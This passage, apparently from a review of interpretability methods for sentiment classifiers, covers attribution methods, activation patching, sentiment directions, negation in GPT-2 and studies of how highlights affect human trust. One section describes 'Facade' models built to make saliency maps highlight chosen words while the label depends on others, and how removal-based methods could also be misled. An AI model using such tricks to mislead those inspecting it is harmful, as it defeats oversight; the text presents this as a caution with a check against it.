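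For each head, this is the same signed product as in the earlier "not good" example. HTA and LIME both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. It needs only one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the selected heads, the average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 to 6 percentage points, which supports the choice of heads.

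HTA had an advantage in this test because it was designed after a study of how GPT-2 processes these same names. The comparison also left out the signs of the scores, so it does not show whether HTA gets the direction of a token's effect right. In a decoder, HTA can also give a high score to the wrong word. For the rating "4/10", it scores "10" higher than "4", because the model can interpret the rating only once it has both numbers. A full stop may also get a high score, because its position holds information from the whole sentence.

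### When methods disagree

Users rarely know in advance which tokens the model relied on, and different methods may give them very different maps for the same label. Bastings and colleagues give an example from SST-2 in which a BERT model classifies a sentence containing the token "eastwood". Saliency ranks this token highest in the sentence, input times gradient and LIME rank it lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model has learned to associate certain names with good reviews could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

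Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Saliency has no sign, so a token that strongly opposes the label can rank first by saliency and last by a signed method. A word's effect also depends on what it is compared with. But the tests with planted tokens show that some disagreement is error, since the methods gave different results even when only one or two tokens could have determined the label.

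Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right. For BERT, input times gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision in all six tests on film reviews, and both found the single planted token in SST-2 only 29% of the time. It is better to plant a similar clue in a copy of the model, choose the method that finds it most reliably, and apply that method to the original. This requires retraining, so it is an option for developers but not for most users of a closed model.

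### Models with misleading gradients

All these tests assume that the developer has not tried to fool the method. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) that gradients can be as misleading as attention weights. They merged an ordinary model with a second one, called a Facade, which hardly affects the predictions but has large gradients at words the developer chooses, such as "the" and "of". Saliency maps of the merged model highlight those words, even though the label still depends on other words.

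This is possible because a function can be very small and still have a steep slope. The term 0.01 sin(500x) never changes the margin by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 5. If we added this term to a model whose important words have gradients of about 1, it would dominate the heat map.

Completeness does not prevent this either. Suppose a model contains the term 0.01 sin(500(x₁ − x₂)), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Since x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the straight path from baseline to input, the term stays at zero. But its slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are +5 and −5 at every step, so integrated gradients give them scores of +5 and −5. These scores add up to zero, as completeness requires, but they wrongly indicate that the model has two large effects that cancel.

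Leave-one-out is much harder to fool in this way, because removing a word can change such a term by at most 0.02. But a developer could mislead removal-based methods by training a model to respond differently to texts with missing words. To guard against both tricks, it is better to check a supplied heat map with natural replacements, such as "dull" for "charming", than with another gradient method.

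### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods can fail even when nobody has manipulated the model. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a fairly flexible class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

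Under these assumptions, a person who sees only the scores may be unable to do better than guessing on some questions about the model, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. For example, take two functions of one input. Let f(x) = x/2, and let g rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1.5, then fall steadily, passing through 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, both functions go from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1. But a small increase from x = 2 raises f and lowers g.

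For a review, x might be the strength of the praise. A score of +1 for "good" does not mean that "great" would raise the margin further, since a model could have learned to give exaggerated praise less weight.

The theorems are worst-case results, showing that the scores are uninformative for some possible models, but a particular sentiment classifier may not be one of them. If a developer knows that a model behaves almost linearly near the text, f and g are no longer equally likely. The theorems also don't cover saliency, attention or leave-one-out, because these methods are not complete. Each of these can still fail in other ways. Saliency, for example, gives a score of zero to a word whose effect has levelled off.

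The theorems also don't rule out testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, and they show that running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then answer it better than complex attribution methods. For example, a user can find out whether "great" would make the model rate a review more positively than "good" by replacing the word and running the model again.

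## What the tools and internal experiments show about how polarity is computed

A typical heat map suggests that the model finds the words of praise and complaint, adds them up, and reverses any that follow a "not". To test this account, researchers have to change values inside the model and see whether the label changes. Their experiments support parts of it, but they also show that sentiment information collects at commas, full stops and label words.

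### What heat maps suggest

Heat maps are weaker evidence for the simple account than hand-picked examples suggest. For *SAINT*, Yimam, Belay and colleagues collected between 1,498 and 1,879 posts and comments in each of Amharic, English, German and Hausa. One expert per language marked the phrases that express positive or negative sentiment. The researchers then fine-tuned six encoders, calculated integrated gradients for each label, and used the sign of each word's score to classify the word as positive or negative.

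The maps rarely matched the experts' marks. The F1 score for agreement ranged from 6%, on English with RoBERTa, to 24%, on German with an encoder adapted to African social media. Part of the mismatch comes from how the two were compared. A cut-off at zero leaves almost no word neutral, so even a good map would mark more words than the expert did. The experts also had to mark unbroken phrases with a single polarity, whereas integrated gradients can give neighbouring words opposite signs. In addition, the classifiers often chose the wrong label, and a faithful map of a wrong decision should not match marks that justify the right one.

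When Yimam and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to tag the words itself, it came closer to the experts, with 34% to 44%. That makes its tags more plausible but not more faithful. The study has no separate figures for negators, so it can't show whether the maps treated "not" correctly.

Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025), in *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, tried to show how scores develop inside a BERT model fine-tuned on SST. They replaced whole phrases with padding tokens and calculated Shapley values at the embedding layer and again at the encoder layer. In a review saying that two actors are not typical romantic leads "but they bring a fresh, quirky charm to the formula", the phrase "a fresh, quirky charm" had a negative score at the embedding layer and a positive one at the encoder layer. In "Read the book, forget the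 movie!", the score for "forget the movie" also changed from negative to strongly positive, although that phrase is the criticism.

Thogesan and colleagues attribute the first result to the embedding layer, which they say associates such words with criticism in context. But embeddings do not depend on context, so the negative score probably reflects something else, such as how the rest of the model responds to padding.

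The paper's third example is a sarcastic complaint about a late delivery, which the model labelled positive. "Oh great, another email" and "I just love waiting" pushed the label toward positive, while "waiting an extra week" pushed it toward negative. This fits the simple account, since the model seems to have taken "great" and "love" literally. But the paper discusses only these three sentences in detail and does not test whether the layer scores are faithful.

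### Label words in few-shot prompts

Users often classify text with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few labelled examples in the prompt before the text to be classified. For sentiment, each example consists of "Review:", a text, "Sentiment:" and the label "Positive" or "Negative". The review to be classified comes last, followed by "Sentiment:", and the model supplies the label.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, traced how the examples affect the answer in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each layer, they multiplied every attention weight by the gradient of the loss (the model's error on the correct label) with respect to that weight:

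I = | Σ_heads A ⊙ ∂L/∂A |

"Label Words are Anchors" then compared the average score for three kinds of connection. In early layers, the connections from the example texts to the label words were prominent. In later layers, the strongest connections ran from the label words to the final position, where the model chooses its answer. This suggests that a label word first collects information about its example and then passes it to the final position, which is why the paper calls label words "anchors".

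To test the first step, they set the attention weights from the label words to all earlier words to zero. Doing this in the first five layers changed the model's answers substantially. Doing it in the last five layers, or isolating the same number of random words instead, had almost no effect. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, behaved the same way.

The evidence for the second step is mostly correlational. In later layers, the final position tended to attend more to the label word that the model went on to choose. Averaged over sentiment and three other tasks, this attention predicted the model's choice with an area under the curve of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Attention weights are quite informative at this point because the positions being compared are the candidate answers.

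A further experiment supports both steps. Wang and colleagues removed the example texts and kept only the internal vectors of the label words and of formatting such as "Review:". GPT-J's average accuracy on the four tasks fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. When they used the vectors of random words instead of those of the label words, it fell to 31.5%. The label words' vectors must contain much of what the model takes from the examples.

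They also trained a small set of multipliers for the attention on label words, using eight extra reviews for the sentiment task. This raised GPT2-XL's accuracy on SST-2 from 61.3% to 90.1%, which shows that attention to label words can control the answer. But the starting accuracy was not far above guessing, so an account of how GPT2-XL uses examples may not describe a model that labels film reviews well without them.

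In a few-shot prompt, the position of a label word such as "Positive" may hold information from the whole example before it. A bright label word in a heat map therefore does not mean that the model simply copied the word.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from another input and measures the change in the output. Tigges and colleagues use pairs of prompts that have the same length but opposite sentiment, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The procedure has three steps:

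1. Run the model on "great" and save its internal values.
2. Run it on "terrible" and record the polarity margin.
3. Run it on "terrible" again, but replace one chosen value, such as the output of one head at one position, with the saved value from "great".

If the margin moves towards the margin for "great", the replaced value carried information that affects the label. If the margin doesn't move, either the value was irrelevant or another part of the model compensated for the change. Unlike deleting a word, patching leaves the text intact, and the inserted value comes from a normal sentence. However, patching can still create a combination of values that the model would never produce by itself.

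The prompts need the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Negation makes this difficult because "not good" has one more token than "good". A researcher can compare "not good" with "very good" instead.

Directional patching replaces only part of a vector. If d is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

a_patched = a_terrible − (a_terrible · d) d + (a_great · d) d

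Suppose each vector has two numbers and the sentiment direction d is (1, 0). The vector for "terrible" is (−3, 5) and the one for "great" is (2, 1). The patch replaces the −3 with 2, giving (2, 5), which has the sentiment of "great" and keeps everything else from "terrible". If this changes the label, the model uses that direction to determine sentiment.

Ablation removes information by setting a value to zero or to its average over many texts, so that the value no longer differs between positive and negative reviews. Patching instead replaces the value with one from a paired text. Both methods can act on a whole vector or on one direction.

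### The sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues looked for a single direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative content. They started with made-up reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", in which both blanks had the same polarity. They used several methods to find a direction from the vectors at the adjectives. The simplest, k-means, sorts the vectors into two clusters without using the polarity labels, and the direction is the line from one cluster's centre to the other's. Logistic regression uses the labels to find the direction that best separates positive from negative vectors. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) searches for the direction along which patching changes the model's answer most.

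In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, the three directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 means identical. A random direction had a similarity of 0.02 or less to each of them. A direction found by k-means on a few dozen English adjectives also assigned sensible polarity to nouns, medical terms and, in a middle layer, the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

This shows only that the direction correlates with sentiment. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers patched it in Pythia-1.4b on the made-up reviews, with held-out adjectives, and on 460 pairs of phrases from SST. The last column gives the average change in the margin, where 100% means the margin changed sign and kept its size.

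| Direction | Labels flipped, made-up reviews | Labels flipped, SST | Change in margin, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Changing one number per position in a single layer reversed more than half of the labels on real phrases, even though DAS had learned the direction from a handful of artificial sentences. The directions found by the two simpler methods reversed only about 15% to 17% of labels, so a direction can separate positive and negative words well and still have a modest effect on the answer. DAS did better because it optimises that effect directly. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may also overfit or push the model into unusual states, so they report the simpler methods as a check. They also chose the best layer for each method after seeing the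 results, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

DAS did no better with two or three directions. With three, it flipped 39.4% of the SST labels, probably because the extra directions fitted peculiarities of the made-up reviews.

The ablation experiments removed the sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8b at every token and in every layer. On 2,000 whole IMDb reviews that the model had labelled correctly, this reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. On SST sentences, it reduced accuracy from 100% to 62% and the margin by 71%. Removing random directions changed accuracy and the margin by less than 1% each.

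These large effects do not prove that the model computes polarity only along one direction. A random direction is a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it carries little information that the model uses. Removing a direction that encodes some other property, such as topic, would be a stricter test. The ablation also included the final position, so it may have erased part of the model's answer as well as the evidence for it.

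### Sentiment at commas and full stops

The researchers found that the model carried some sentiment directly from the opinion words to the end of the prompt, and some first to a nearby comma, full stop or noun. They call the indirect route summarization. It is possible because a comma's position can receive information from everything before it, even though the comma itself has no polarity.

The researchers measured this with short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation. The prompt ends with "Jack feels very". They patched in value vectors, the content that attention heads pass on, from a story with the preferences reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the patch could not change where the heads attended.

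| Patched positions in Pythia-2.8b | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "Jack loves parties" | −38% |
| Commas and full stops | −37% |
| All positions | −75% |

The punctuation mattered as much as the phrases that stated the preference. The two effects add up to the total effect, which suggests that the punctuation and the phrases influence the answer separately.

In another version, the researchers put irrelevant sentences, about hats and bicycles for example, between the preferences and the end of the story. They then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases:

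| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, the full stops had a larger effect than the words expressing the preference. If the trend continues in longer texts, punctuation could matter even more in a 400-word review than in an SST sentence. But the experiment stops at 22 tokens per preference, and the stories all follow one template.

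The comma result also holds for real reviews. The researchers took SST sentences that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b labelled correctly. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy from 100% to 82%, nearly half of the 38-point drop from removing it everywhere. It reduced the margin by 18%, about a quarter of the 71% reduction from removing the direction everywhere. The labels that changed presumably had small margins, which a modest loss can reverse.

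Replacing the entire vector at each comma with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, almost the same effect as changing only the vector's component along the sentiment direction. So nearly all of the commas' contribution to the label lay along that direction.

Attention to punctuation can be relevant to sentiment, because a comma after "a dull, lifeless sequel" can contain the model's negative judgment of the sequel. People often remove this attention from the map as noise, as they do with attention sinks such as the beginning-of-sequence token, but that token can't receive any information from the review.

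Scores for input tokens have the opposite problem, since they don't show which positions carry a word's effect. Suppose "loves" adds 4.0 to the margin, half of it directly and half through the comma. An ideal input-level method gives "loves" +4.0 and the comma 0, because the comma's own embedding contributes nothing. A method that measures what each position sends to the final position gives +2.0 to each. Both results are correct, but most users want the first because it identifies the word that caused the label. The second shows the route the effect took, which matters to a developer who wants to change how the model works.

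Deleting the comma would not reveal the route the information took either, because the model would recompute everything for the new text and might store the same information at the next word. The label could then stay the same even if the comma's position was essential in the original run.

### Where GPT-2 handles negation

Three studies examine negation in GPT-2 small, and they point to different parts of its 12 layers.

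Tigges and colleagues followed the sentiment direction through the layers for 27 short negated phrases. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it.", the words "fail" and "doubt" start out negative and become positive after a few layers. Between the first and tenth layers, the sign changed at the negated word in 96% to 100% of the phrases, depending on how the researchers found the direction. With the DAS direction, the typical change was 107% of the starting value, so many words ended up close to neutral rather than strongly reversed. This agrees with how people use negation, since "not terrible" is rarely high praise. The researchers did not patch the change to test whether the model's answer depended on it.

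Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, did use patching. He trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to read sentiment from the last layer, which it did with 95% accuracy. He then swapped values between paired sentences one layer at a time and measured how the probe's output changed. In his first set of tests, layers 0 to 3 responded most to changes of sentiment words, and their response was much the same whatever the surrounding sentence. This fits the idea that early layers register the polarity of individual words.

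The second set had 8,000 pairs covering negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other effects of context. Simple negation, intensified negation and sarcasm all peaked at layer 11, the last one. None of the effects peaked in the middle layers, where Hatua had expected them to. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, compared with 39% for layers 4 to 7 and 15% for layers 0 to 3. He concludes that GPT-2 integrates context in the late layers through one shared mechanism.

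His own results make this conclusion doubtful. Double negation peaked at layer 1, and the effect of genre, as when "haunting" describes a horror film or a romantic comedy, peaked at layer 2. Swapping "incredible" for "abysmal" peaked at layer 11, while swapping "pleasant" for "horrible" peaked at layer 0. These two swaps are nearly the same kind of change, and neither involves context, so the peaks may depend partly on the measuring method. The probe reads the last layer, so few layers remain to dilute or correct a value patched in close to it. The double-negation pairs also change the sentiment words themselves, from "wasn't bad at all, actually decent" to "wasn't good at all, actually disappointing", which could explain their early peak.

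Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, found the strongest effects in layers 4 to 6. They wrote 12,000 pairs of sentences about facts, abilities and preferences, such as what someone can or cannot do. For each pair they compared the probability of the same next word t after the affirmative beginning a and the negated beginning n:

NES = log P(t | a) − log P(t | n)

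Researchers replaced the attention output at the last position of the negated beginning with the output from the affirmative beginning. This changed the score most at a few heads in the middle layers, especially one in layer 4 and one in layer 5. Switching off these heads raised the score for all five forms of negation tested, including "never" and "can't", whereas switching off random heads had little effect.

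Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure to respond to negation, but this interpretation is questionable. If t is "France", a model that understands "not" should find it less likely after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which gives a positive score. The 100% failure rate they report for sentences about capitals would then be a success. The patching result is also puzzling, because inserting affirmative values should bring the two probabilities closer together and move the score towards zero. On the ability sentences, the patch instead raised the average score, which was already positive at 0.96.

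On 360 sentence pairs from an outside benchmark, switching off the heads lowered the average score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, instead of raising it. So the evidence that these heads affect sentences with negation is stronger than the evidence about what they do.

| Study | Sentences | Intervention | Measure | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Negated sentiment words | None | Sentiment direction at the negated word | Sign changes after a few layers |
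| Hatua | Reviews and remarks with sentiment | Values swapped one layer at a time | Probe on the last layer | Mostly 8 to 11 |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | Facts, abilities and preferences | Attention output at one position | Probability of the next word | 4 to 6 |

The accounts may be compatible. GPT-2 could combine "not" with "good" in the middle layers, at the position of "good", and move the result to the final position in the late layers. A probe on the last layer would then mainly detect the second step, while patching the middle heads would disrupt the first.

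One experiment could separate these possibilities. A researcher would take pairs of equal length, such as "The film is very good" and "The film is not good", and add the same prompt for a label. They would then patch the residual stream at "good" and at the final position separately, layer by layer, and measure the change in the polarity margin. If the middle layers combine the words, patching "good" should start to affect the margin around layers 4 to 6 and lose its effect once the information has reached the final position. Patching the final position should matter only after that. If layers 8 to 11 combine the words, patching "good" in layer 7 should do very little, because its vector would still be similar in both sentences. Patching the commas and full stops as well would show whether they carry the negated meaning.

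### Probing Llama models

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, 2025) looked for sentiment in newer and larger decoders, the Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on the residual stream of every layer and compared several ways of combining a text's token vectors into one. The simplest uses only the last token's vector, and others take the average, maximum or minimum over all tokens. The table compares the accuracy of these probes with the same model's accuracy when prompted for a label without examples.

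| Model and data | Prompted model | Best probe on the last token | Best probe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, SST-2 | 72.1% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| 3B, SST-2 | 77.6% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| 8B, SST-2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 1B, IMDb | 69.0% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| 3B, IMDb | 84.0% | 91.8% | 95.2% |
| 8B, IMDb | 94.6% | 92.7% | 95.8% |

Linear probes were among the best, so a single direction also seems to largely capture polarity in these models. Probes that used all the tokens did better than those that used only the last one, particularly on the longer IMDb reviews. This is consistent with sentiment remaining spread over many positions, as in Pythia, although the study did not examine punctuation.

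The 1B model shows why a probe can't replace patching. A classifier probe trained on its residual stream labeled 94.5% of SST-2 sentences correctly, but the model's own answers were correct for only 72.1%, so the model evidently didn't use much of the information the probe found. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 91.5% when the prompt asked it to reason first, so the prompt can affect how much of the information the model uses. An explanation based on the probe would describe the probe's label, which may differ from the model's.

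Di Palma and colleagues conclude that polarity is easiest to detect in the middle layers. Their results support this when probes use only the last token, but when probes use all tokens, the differences between layers are tiny. For the 8B model on SST-2, the best probe used layer 3 and beat the next best, at layer 14, by 0.06 percentage points, or about one sentence out of 1,821. For six emotions, such as joy and anger, the best 8B probe used layer 0, where the model has done little to combine words. Many of those texts probably contain a word that indicates the emotion.

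### The size of the models

Most of these models are small by current standards. The three accounts of negation concern a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The main experiments on the sentiment direction use Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and those on label words use models with up to 6 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama is larger, but Di Palma and colleagues did not intervene in it.

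Some evidence suggests that the findings extend beyond single models. Tigges and colleagues repeated their main experiments with models from the Gemma, Qwen and StableLM families and reported consistent results. They also found summarization mainly in larger models that were better at labelling without examples, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to very weak models. Exact layer numbers are much less likely to carry over, because a model with 80 layers has no obvious counterpart to layer 5 of GPT-2.

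Anyone with access to a larger model's weights can repeat the comma experiment on that model. It requires no training, only a set of correctly labelled reviews and the average vector at their commas in each layer.

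## How highlighted words affect people's trust and reliance

A heat map can change how people treat a model's label, whether or not it shows them how the model chose that label. Studies of this effect measure three outcomes, which they sometimes conflate: stated trust (how much people say they trust the model), agreement (how often they accept its answer), and calibrated reliance (accepting the answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong).

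### Why agreement can rise without a gain in accuracy

In an invented example, a model labels 50 reviews and gets 42 right. A person sees each label without highlights and decides whether to accept it, then does the same with highlights on 50 similar reviews.

| | Right labels accepted (of 42) | Wrong labels accepted (of 8) | Agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 40 | 4 | 88% | 88% |
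| With highlights | 41 | 5 | 92% | 88% |

The highlights made the person agree more often, but one more wrong label cancelled out one more right one. With two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one, so

accuracy = p a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

where p is the model's accuracy, a is the share of right labels that the person accepts, and b is the share of wrong labels that the person accepts. At p = 0.84, a rise of one percentage point in a makes up for a rise of 5.25 points in b. When a model is usually right, overall accuracy can therefore hide a large increase in accepted errors. That matters most if the person's job is to catch the model's mistakes.

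*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. In its account, trust requires risk, so a person who has nothing to lose from a wrong label can neither trust nor distrust the model. Trusting the model means believing that it will keep a particular "contract", such as labelling reviews correctly. That trust is warranted if it comes from the model's actual ability to keep the contract and unwarranted otherwise, for example if it comes from an attractive display.

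They also argue that trust in a model's correctness requires the user to distinguish the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong, which is different from believing that the model is good overall. Users could have this kind of trust in a model that is right only half of the time if an explanation showed them which kinds of review it handles well. This is close to calibrated reliance, but it is a belief rather than a behaviour.

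Warranted trust can be intrinsic, when it rests on the model's observable reasoning, or extrinsic, when it rests on the model's past behaviour. A heat map is meant to support intrinsic trust, which it can do only if it is faithful. Someone who has checked the model's labels on 50 reviews has grounds for extrinsic trust without any map. The students who gave manipulated attention maps fairly high ratings had unwarranted trust in them.

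### Beer and book reviews

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested highlights on beer and book reviews. They also tested written explanations on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers across the three tasks.

Earlier studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions, but the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. With a gap that large, anything that makes people agree with the model raises their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which people and the model did about equally well. The model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, labelled 84% of each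 set correctly. In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right.

About 100 people took part in each condition:

| Condition | What people saw in addition to the review |
|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing |
| Confidence | The model's label and its confidence |
| One-sided highlights | Also the words that LIME scored highest for that label |
| Two-sided highlights | Also the top words for the opposite label, in a second colour |
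| Adaptive highlights | Two-sided if confidence was below about 89%, otherwise one-sided |
| Expert highlights | Like adaptive, but with phrases that a researcher had picked |

Participants earned five cents for each correct label and a bonus if their accuracy passed 90%, which they could not reach by simply following the model. They learned the correct answer after each review.

In the main study, people working alone were 82% accurate on beer reviews. When they saw the model's label and confidence, they reached 89%, which was better than people or the model did alone. With one-sided highlights they reached 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On all three tasks, no kind of explanation led to significantly higher accuracy than the label and confidence did, even when a researcher had picked the phrases.

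The average combines two opposite effects. One-sided highlights raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it on beer reviews when the model was wrong. Since there were only two labels, this means that people followed the model's advice more often in both cases. Written explanations had the same effect on the LSAT questions.

For book reviews, however, people who saw one-sided highlights were 5% more accurate when the model was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most participants could spot those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely on the model less after seeing obvious mistakes. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews. But the model made only eight mistakes in each set, so a few unusual reviews could explain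 the difference between beer and books.

More faithful highlights would not necessarily keep readers from accepting wrong advice. When the model is wrong, a faithful map highlights the words that caused the error, and those words are often real evidence for the wrong label. In one mostly negative book review, the model predicted "positive" with 62.7% confidence, and the display highlighted the most positive sentence. A reader who stopped at that sentence would probably agree with the model. Also highlighting the most negative sentence, in another colour, gives the reader a reason to keep reading. Two-sided highlights made people agree with the model less often when its confidence was low, but not enough to raise their overall accuracy.

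Participants who saw expert highlights were also more likely to rate the model's assistance useful than those who saw only its confidence, but their labels were no more accurate. The shares who rated it useful were 70% and 57% for beer reviews, and 65% and 49% for book reviews.

Everyone who saw highlights also saw a confidence score, so the experiment measures only what highlights add to the score. Highlights alone might have a larger effect. Bansal and colleagues also left out ambiguous reviews so that each remaining review had a clear correct label, but people may need the most help with the ambiguous ones. Since no group saw random highlights, the results do not show whether people responded to the highlighted words or to the presence of an explanation.

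### Predicting the model's answers

Another way to test an explanation is to ask people to predict the model's labels, including the wrong ones, which they should be able to do if they understand why it labels reviews as it does. Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. (Gagan Bansal led the study of beer and book reviews.) The model was a BiLSTM that labelled one-sentence film reviews with 81% accuracy.

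In the first test, students studied 16 reviews with the model's labels and predicted its labels for new reviews. They then studied the same 16 reviews with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In the second test, they saw a review and the model's label and predicted how the model would label an edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original label. The model had labeled half of the reviews correctly and half incorrectly, so students could not succeed by always giving the correct label.

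The students tried five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives words that nearly guarantee the label; prototypes, which compare the review with a similar known one; decision boundaries, which show edits that would reverse the label; and a combination of all four. A second task used records of people's income instead of text.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, film reviews | Change in accuracy, income records |
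|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 points | +11.25 points |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 |
| All four combined | +3.80 | +0.33 |

Without explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of the labels for film reviews and 70.7% for income records. Only LIME's effect on income records was statistically significant. On film reviews, the 95% confidence interval for LIME's effect runs from about −9 to +11 points, which includes both useful and harmful effects.

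Word scores can help people predict how a model will label an edited review. The model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive scores and "sucks" a small negative one, which suggested that the label would stay positive if "bothers" replaced "sucks" and the other two words stayed. The label did stay positive, and five of the six students who saw LIME or prototype explanations predicted this, up from three before they saw them.

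The other review began "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the label changed from positive to negative. LIME had scored all three original words close to zero, so its explanation gave no sign that replacing them would change the label. Only 7 of 13 students predicted the change correctly after seeing explanations. Scores for the original words could not show how the model would respond to new ones, a limit that the impossibility theorems also describe.

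Students could not tell which explanations would help them. They rated LIME highest on film reviews, at an average of 4.78 out of 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. But a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is compatible with no relationship.

### How people misread the colours

Part of the difficulty may be that people do not read a heat map as its designer intended. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words in different strengths of red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the colours were random, the researchers could separate the effect of a word's colour from that of its other properties.

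They repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. The table shows which properties significantly affected the ratings.

| Property | Random colours, English reviews | Random colours, German fact-checking | Integrated gradients, English reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour strength | Yes | Yes | Yes |
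| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order in which sentences appeared | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| The word's own polarity | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Word position | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Colour strength had by far the largest effect in the English study, so people mostly responded to what the map displayed. Only word length distorted ratings in all three studies. In the English study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may make it look more important. Word position mattered only in the German study, so there is little evidence that it distorts how people read sentiment maps.

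In the first English study, participants rated strongly positive and strongly negative words higher than their colour justified. They seem to have partly answered the easier question of which words they would use themselves to judge the review. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they could not see why it would be important. But in the models that Tigges and colleagues studied, full stops can carry sentiment from earlier words, so a reader may dismiss a correct highlight.

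The colouring of neighbouring words also affects how important a word looks. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 crowdworkers to rate how important words in Wikipedia sentences were to a supposed fact-checking model. With random colours, a strongly coloured word could make the next word look more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made a word look less important. With colours based on SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead.

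If "not good" works like such a phrase, a dark "not" could change how important "good" looks, even though the colour of "good" stays the same. Neither study tested this, and both used maps with a single colour, so the results may differ for maps with red and green. Jacovi and colleagues say their result proves that the effect exists in one common setting but does not estimate how often it occurs.

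Some of the distortions are avoidable. In their third study, Schuff and colleagues compared the ordinary map with a bar above each word and with a map whose colours they adjusted to compensate for the expected errors. The bars removed the effect of word length because every word had the same space for its bar. The adjusted colours removed the effect of sentence order but distorted the effect of word length in a different way. Neither change removed most of the other effects.

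### Written explanations from language models

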